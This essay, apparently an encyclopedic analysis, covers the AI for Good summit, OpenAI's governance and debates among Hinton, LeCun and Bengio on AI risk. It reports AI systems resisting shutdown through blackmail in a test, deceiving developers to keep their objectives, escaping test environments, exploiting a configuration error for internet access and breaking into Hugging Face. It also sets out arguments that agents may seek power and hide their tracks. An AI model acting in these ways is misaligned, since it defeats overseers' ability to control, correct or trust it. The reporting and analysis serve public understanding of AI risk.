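Altman was much firmer before the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Stanciuc, he said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train models without a strong case that they will stay under human control. That is close to the principle behind a question he had deflected in Geneva, when Thompson asked about releasing models that nobody understands. OpenAI has also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

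### OpenAI's governance since 2024

Altman at first sat on the new safety committee, but he left it that September. The committee belongs to the board of the non-profit foundation that oversees OpenAI's business. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University chairs it, and it now has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI had wanted to become an ordinary for-profit company, but after wide opposition it changed the plan and the foundation kept part of its power, according to *OpenAI新任董事会高官* on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track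 to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's current safeguards. EconoTimes reports that a model must now pass one safety review before employees may use it and another before the public can. When employees disagree about whether to disclose an incident, an internal advisory group decides. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

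These are stronger controls than Altman could point to in 2024, but most are still self-governance, which Toner and McCauley objected to. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Some checks now come from outside. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework matching its practices to laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that METR and three other organisations are to examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. California has also sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their test environments.

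### Hinton's case for compulsory spending

Hinton was interviewed after Altman and was not reassured. On 31 May 2024 he told Thompson that the world had seen the result of an experiment that pitted safety against profits, and that profits had clearly won. He admitted that the conditions were not ideal, because OpenAI's staff had been about to sell shares when the board tried to remove Altman.

Hinton's remedy resembled Harris's, except that he wanted governments to enforce it. He said they should insist that companies devote "comparable resources" to safety, much as governments can make an oil company pay to clean up its waste. When Thompson asked whether the UN should set up a safety institute, Hinton said the UN was short of money and that he would rather it fed people in Gaza. He said the two billion dollars Canada had put into computing for universities and start-ups was nothing compared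 with what the big companies could spend.

A spending rule would have to address Altman's point about classification. An inspector can see whether an oil company has cleaned up a dump, but an AI company could claim to comply by relabeling ordinary product work as safety. The rule would therefore need a definition of safety work and auditors with access to the accounts, but the difficulty of classification hardly justifies having no rule.

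### From subgoals to power

Hinton wants so much safety work because he thinks a capable AI agent may seek power even if nobody gave it that aim, an argument he made in both his interviews. A useful agent has to break a task into subgoals. If someone in Europe asks it to get them to North America, it needs the subgoal of getting them to an airport. Once a system can set its own subgoals, it may try to get more control, because that helps with almost any task. Staying switched on also helps, as in Russell's example of the machine sent to fetch coffee. In 2024 Hinton added that an AI might work out that it could serve people best by controlling everything, and that if it ever became slightly more interested in itself than in them, "we'd be done for".

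The first steps are persuasive, but they show only a tendency. Hinton said power is useful "other things being equal", and other things may not be equal if training has taught the system to respect limits or if a power grab is likely to fail. An agent also needs little power for a task like booking a flight. Hinton accepted part of this. When Thompson imagined an AI tying him up to get him to the airport on time, Hinton replied that a very intelligent system should be able to avoid actions so obviously against human interests, if people had trained it to care about those interests.

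The two met again on 9 July 2025, after Hinton had won a Nobel Prize. In dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he compared today's AI to a cute tiger cub that will grow up. As evidence, he cited a language model that had decided to blackmail the engineer who was about to turn it off, though nobody had trained it to. He was probably referring to a test that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had described that May. The engineer was fictional, and the researchers had deliberately left the model few other options. The test therefore shows that a model can resort to blackmail to survive, but gives little indication of how often one would in ordinary use. More recent evidence is less artificial. According to Сизов, Christiano argued in September 2026 that training agents to earn as much reward as possible could lead them to seek power and hide their tracks, and that recent incidents suggest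 this is no longer only a theory.

Thompson asked about the figure Hinton was known for, a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years. "More or less, yes," Hinton said, meaning a 20% chance that AI kills everyone. He added that such numbers were "all just gut feelings" and that there was no good way to estimate them. His record of predicting dates supports some caution, since in 2016 he expected AI to read most medical scans within about five years, and he now thought he had been wrong by about a factor of three. But a probability far below 20% would still justify a great deal of safety work.

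### LeCun's objections

The organisers had hoped Hinton would debate Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio. The debate did not happen, so Thompson interviewed LeCun on 8 July and put his views to Hinton the next day. LeCun's own words, in dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), are more qualified than Thompson's summary.

LeCun first objected that language models cannot become dangerous enough. He said they do not adequately understand the physical world, remember, reason or plan. He added that they use a fixed amount of computation on each word, however hard the question. They also learn from text, he said, although a four-year-old has taken in as much information through vision as the largest models have from all public writing. He wanted to replace them with a design called JEPA, which learns by predicting in abstract terms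 what happens in a video and ignores details nobody could predict.

Hinton replied that AI was getting better in all those areas and was already very good at persuading people. Thompson then cited a paper by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models failed as puzzles got harder. Hinton thought that a model that gives up on a very hard problem can still reason, but only to a limited extent, as is true of a person who gives up. Later events have supported his view. A model that writes out its reasoning can use more computation on a harder question by writing more, and in September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

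LeCun's objection implies only that the danger is further off. He had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in nearly every domain, possibly within a decade, though he thought it would take at least five years just to get on a good path. Thompson left this out when he told Hinton that, on LeCun's view, people could "relax a little bit".

LeCun's second objection was that engineers will build future systems to be safe. Each system will only be able to pursue its objective within its guardrails, which he called "safe by construction". He said progress will be gradual, passing through machines as clever as a rat or a cat, so there will be time to get the design right. He also said an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to people as your next jetliner is to blow up. Thompson pointed out that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun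 answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driving also needs official approval, and that chatbots don't need it because the risk of major harm from them is small.

But the safety record of jetliners comes from decades of actual flights, and nobody had yet built the kind of AI LeCun was describing. He admitted that designing the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem". This problem also worries Russell, because a machine that can only pursue its objective is only as safe as that objective. When Thompson suggested that someone would have to design bad intentions into an AI, Hinton replied with the argument about subgoals, that a system could develop such aims by itself. LeCun's guardrails might prevent this if they worked, but they would not apply to the language models already in use, which he said have only weakly specified objectives.

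Hinton wanted international institutes to study how to make AI benevolent, and hoped that the United States and China could at least cooperate on training systems not to want to take over. LeCun also favoured international cooperation, but because he thought the biggest danger, at least in the short term, was that a few companies in America or China would supply the assistants through which everyone gets information. He proposed that countries train an open-source model together while each keeps its own data, and the audience cheered at the mention of data sovereignty. He has since left Meta and is executive chairman of AMI Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). At the UN's Open Source Week in 2026, he was still calling fears about AI overblown (Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*).

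## The organisers' position and how the summit compares with safety-focused forums

Opening the summit on 8 July 2025, ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin said the biggest risk "isn't AI eliminating the human race" but the race to build AI into everything before anyone knows well enough how this will affect people and the planet. Mishra (2025) reported the remark for UN News in *UN summit confronts AI’s dawn of wonders and warnings*, and Caribou's *What’s enough, what’s safe, and who decides* gives it in nearly the same words.

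Neither quotes what she said a few sentences later. According to Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025), she told the hall that AI prototypes had deceived their own developers in tests to preserve their objectives. She called this "a chilling reminder" of the stakes if people build systems they can't fully control. The only source for her wording is an automatic transcript, but what she described is consistent with experiments AI researchers had already published. So she ranked loss of control below other things but did not dismiss it.

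### Which harms come first

The risk that kept her up at night, she said, was leaving the most vulnerable further behind. At that time 2.6 billion people had never been online, and researchers who mapped the world's AI data centres had found them in only 32 countries. Weak oversight came next. In a survey of ITU's members, 85% of those who replied had no AI policy or strategy. (Mishra turned this into 85% of countries, which is a stronger claim.)

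Misinformation had featured more in Bogdan-Martin's speech the year before, *AI for Good Global Summit 2024* (Bogdan-Martin, 2024). She imagined a genie granting three wishes, which were to use AI to rescue the SDGs, to include everyone in AI innovation, and to make AI systems safe, secure and trustworthy. Under the third wish, she talked about deepfakes in an election year, young people's mental health and cybersecurity. She also said that generative AI had brought the world a step closer to human-level AI, but did not connect this with safety.

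This order makes sense for an agency with 194 member states. Most will never train a frontier model, but all can be harmed by a lack of connectivity or by buying software that fails locally. Bogdan-Martin gave the example of an app for diagnosing sick livestock in West Africa. Its developers had trained it on foreign breeds, so it kept misdiagnosing animals and farmers stopped using it. The members' own priorities are similar. ITU summed up their national statements as "Connectivity first, AI close behind" when they met in Doha in late 2026 for their main policy conference.

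Evanoff raised a less flattering explanation in 2017, that the organisers may avoid whatever embarrasses the companies they work with. The best evidence for this concerns present harms. Abeba Birhane, who studies AI's effects on society at Trinity College Dublin, told Goudarzi (2025, *AI for good, with caveats*) that organisers went through her 2025 keynote with her slide by slide about two hours before she gave it. By her account, they had her remove mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, change "genocide" to "war crimes", and drop a slide linking Meta to illegal data downloads. She refused to remove a slide that opposed AI for war crimes and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon and others, and they eventually let her keep it. If her account is right, the organisers were also nervous about some of the present-day harms that the summit's leader ranks first, at least when a speaker named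 those responsible.

Someone worried about loss of control would reply that Bogdan-Martin's two risks are connected, because the race she warned about makes the outcome she played down more likely. *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio told a meeting in New York in September 2026 that serious risk arises when a system has a goal its makers did not intend, enough capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to act. Embedding AI in hospitals, banks and power grids creates such an environment.

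The ranking also depends on how one weighs present harms against possible future ones. Even if the chance of extinction were 1% rather than Hinton's 20%, the expected loss would be about 80 million lives, including people in countries without data centres.

A defender of ITU could answer that guessed probabilities can justify almost anything, and that ITU knows how to connect villages but has no power over AI training runs in California. That is a good reason for ITU to spend its money on connectivity, but it does not show that exclusion is the bigger risk.

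### What the summit produces

ITU's standards groups work all year and use the summit to show results and start new projects. By July 2025 they had published over 150 AI-related standards and had more than 100 in development. In *AI for Good 2026*, Onoe (2026), who directs ITU's standards bureau, describes a database that combines ITU's AI standards with those of six other bodies.

Training is the other large product. In *Together for AI for Good*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) said ITU's AI Skills Coalition had 70 partners and offered more than 200 courses in 13 languages. There are also competitions, one of which the engineer Israel Adegoke won with a speech system for health questionnaires in Kiswahili that runs offline on cheap devices. The 2025 exhibition filled 20,000 square metres with more than 200 demonstrations, including a flying car and a water-quality monitor modelled on a fish.

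A small part of this output concerns safety. In 2024 ITU brought together specialists in watermarking and in checking where digital content comes from. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI's maker adds to a picture or recording so that software can recognise it as synthetic. Watermarks can help newsrooms and banks detect fakes made with tools from companies that cooperate. They are much less useful against someone who runs an open model and leaves the watermark out, and they have almost nothing to do with whether people can control a very capable system.

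ITU's newer work on agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, is more relevant. Bogdan-Martin pointed out in 2026 that agents were already buying, selling and acting for people without any identification comparable to a phone number or passport. ITU launched a group to prepare identity standards for agents (also covered in *AI beckons to everyone everywhere*, Aragba-Akpore, 2026). With such standards, a bank could turn away an unknown agent or trace a misbehaving one to an owner who can stop it. But verifying an agent's identity doesn't establish what goal it is pursuing, and the scheme covers only agents that identify themselves. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that same month would not have needed to show a credential.

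ITU also announced an Agentic AI Security Monitor at the 2026 closing ceremony. Christus Liberat's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026), a participant's report, describes it as a technical and policy effort to establish whether people can trust how agents behave. The monitor is the closest of the summit's products to AI safety as researchers understand it. Its value will depend on whether companies give it access to their most capable models, including unreleased ones.

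The programme has also covered testing. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) lists a session on "the verification challenge in AI" and a 20-minute session on AI security. Common test standards would give small countries something definite to demand before they buy a system, but they could not certify that a system is free of catastrophic risk, because no existing test can. At the 2026 summit, GZERO Media (2026) interviewed Bengio about why traditional safety testing may no longer be enough.

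ITU's technical standards are also voluntary unless a country writes them into law. The agency administers binding treaties on the use of radio frequencies and international telecommunications, but has none for AI.

### Asilomar, Bletchley and after

Five months before the first AI for Good summit, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, held a conference at Asilomar in California. According to *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the conference spent a whole afternoon on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the technical research that might make its arrival go well. At a workshop beforehand, a "red-team" panel discussed what could go wrong with AGI.

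Russell, Bengio, Schmidhuber and Wallach were all at Asilomar in January and spoke at the first AI for Good summit in Geneva in June. The summit therefore had speakers who knew the problem of controlling advanced AI, but its programme was about something else. Altman, LeCun, Sutskever, Leike, Toner and McCauley were also at Asilomar, which led to 23 principles. One is that people should plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Thousands of people later signed the principles, which are not binding.

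At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

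Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. About a hundred experts review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the known safeguards work.

| Forum | Purpose | Participants | Products | Binding force |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| AI for Good summit, since 2017 | Promote AI that serves the SDGs | UN agencies, governments, companies, researchers, students | Standards, training, projects, exhibitions | None, unless a country writes a standard into law |
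| Asilomar, 2017 | Keep advanced AI beneficial | Invited researchers, scholars and company leaders | 23 principles | None |
| Government summits, 2023 to 2026 | At first safety, later also adoption | Governments, AI companies, invited experts | Declarations, company promises, safety institutes | Political pressure only |
| International AI Safety Report, first full edition 2025 | Review the evidence on capabilities and risks | About 100 experts | Regular reports | None; it makes no policy recommendations |

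The government summits have since moved much closer to ITU's position. The change is visible in their names, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, which was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI. Within days Britain renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute.

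The New Delhi summit was the first of the series in the Global South. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion* reports that panellists at one session agreed to judge AI by how many people can use good services and how many lives improve, not by the size of models. This view is consistent with Bogdan-Martin's. According to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, the moderator of another session recalled that India's prime minister had presented AI adoption as a huge opportunity to pursue responsibly, and that President Macron had made a very similar pitch.

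The New Delhi summit focused on adoption but still included a session on safety, which is roughly what AI for Good had offered since 2018. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) covers the hour-long session on the International AI Safety Report with Bengio, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's institute. When the moderator asked what had changed since 2025, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of agents that work on their own for extended periods.

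### The Global Dialogue, 6 and 7 July 2026

The UN moved towards safety as the governments' series shifted towards development. The General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others could discuss the panel's findings. The panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half and published it on 1 July 2026.

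Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, gave the panel's gravest warning in UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. He said there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and that, as capabilities increase, science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

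At the launch, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Bengio said there were no known technical guarantees that AI will follow instructions, norms or laws, and that the gap between capabilities and ways of managing risk might lead to catastrophic outcomes. This is not a forecast, and science cannot guarantee the safety of most things. But engineers can usually explain why a bridge should stand, and the warning carries weight because Bengio's remarks suggest there is no comparable explanation for AI. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the 40 members had sought consensus and it contained the minimum on which they all agreed.

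The panel makes no recommendations. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio answered that policy advice would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the policy prescriptions would come in Geneva the following week.

The Global Dialogue is a forum for exchanging views and has no power to make rules. It drew representatives of more than 160 countries by ITU's count and more than 170 by the European Union's. The discussions had four themes, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*: opportunities, divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. In the safety discussion, panellists complained that developers often build safeguards without evidence or enough human oversight, and asked for protection throughout a system's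 life, not only during training.

António Guterres gave the Dialogue four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD, 2026). A red line is a use of AI, or an action by an AI, that governments agree to prohibit. Safety and red lines both deal with preventing harm, and transparency would make both easier to check. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) also records his fear that later generations may no longer be able to decide how people and machines live together. ITU's account of the two days mentions no agreement on any specific red line.

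One speaker, Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, connected ITU's concerns with those of the safety researchers. She said that one of the least-discussed divides was in the capacity to oversee AI. A country that cannot evaluate a system before buying it is both excluded and unsafe.

### The summit, 7 to 10 July 2026

The summit opened in the same convention centre on the Dialogue's second day, and much coverage treats the two as one event. The EU's diplomatic service, for example, published its account of the Dialogue under the summit's name. The Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) reports that the summit had 12,000 participants from 177 countries, but ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) gives that number for the whole week, including a third event on digital development. Richardson (2026), in *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland*, reports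 about 4,000 participants for the summit alone.

Richardson attended the summit and found it quite different from the Dialogue. She saw it more as a chance for companies, academics and countries to show off their latest applications, robots and cars. The policy sessions she describes were largely about access, open-source AI and help for developing countries, but in one of them a Chinese participant asked what an autonomous system might do without human oversight and who would be responsible for it.

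A few sessions went further into safety. ITU's *Global Summit*, a list of articles about the event, mentions a panel called "AI is moving fast: here's what actually matters", with Bengio and a research director from Google DeepMind. It also mentions a screening of *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the pace and stakes of AI development, after which Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology took questions. Another panel asked whether social media oversight could be a model for AI. The programme preview, *Inside the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (Bustos Iliescu, 2026), announced discussions of agent security, testing frameworks and deepfakes. Christus Liberat reports that a panel on incentives used the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, and nuclear arms-control talks to argue that nothing about AI's course is inevitable.

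These were a small minority. ITU published more than 40 articles on its AI for Good site between the summit's opening and mid-November, and only a handful are about safety or oversight. The rest cover subjects such as urban heating, music, satellite pictures and awards. This is a crude measure, since ITU chose what to write up, but it matches Richardson's impression.

Bogdan-Martin's keynote on 8 July went further than her 2025 speech. She said agents might soon build other agents with little or no human oversight, and that some people warn the next AI system could be the last one we can control. She answered that technology has agency only "if and when we humans decide to give it", and asked the audience to use their own. This is fine as encouragement to students, but as a reply to the warning it assumes that humans will keep control of that decision, which is the point in dispute. A system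 that deceives its developers, like the prototypes she had described a year earlier, is acting without anyone having decided to let it.

The summit's new political body, the AI for Good Global Commission, will probably not fill the gap. It met for the first time that week, with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce as co-chairs. Compare the Cloud's *Geneva Digital Week closes with a new global AI governance body* (2026) reports that the commission called for urgent action on real-world applications and equitable access. IISD reports that it also called for action on trust.

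### Should the summit leave severe risk to others?

ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) presents the week as a division of labour in which the Dialogue settles on directions and the summit connects "principles with practice". This arrangement has considerable merit. The Dialogue has a mandate from the General Assembly and the support of a scientific panel, while a trade fair is a poor place to negotiate red lines. Health officials who come to Geneva for a diagnostic tool that works offline should be able to find one. Holding the events together also let panel members present their findings at the summit, as ITU said they would.

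The second half of the slogan is the weak part. If safety and red lines are stated priorities of the Dialogue, the practical work that follows should include testing for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents and stopping systems that misbehave. The summit has the engineers, standards bodies and training courses for that, but so far it has used far more of them for applications, with agent identity as the main exception. A course that taught regulators from small countries to evaluate AI systems would answer Aneja's complaint without taking anything from the development agenda.

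The summit's audience also matters, because it includes many of the people who build and buy AI in developing countries. Those who skipped the Dialogue could easily have spent four days at the summit without hearing why the panel thinks control is uncertain. For people who wanted more on extreme risks, GCSP's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) advertised a separate event on the afternoon of 6 July, in the Red Cross federation's auditorium, to launch a proposed compact against AI that enables weapons of mass destruction or permanently escapes human control.

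The Dialogue will move to New York in May 2027, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity*. That June, Switzerland will host the next government summit in the series that began at Bletchley, back-to-back with AI for Good.
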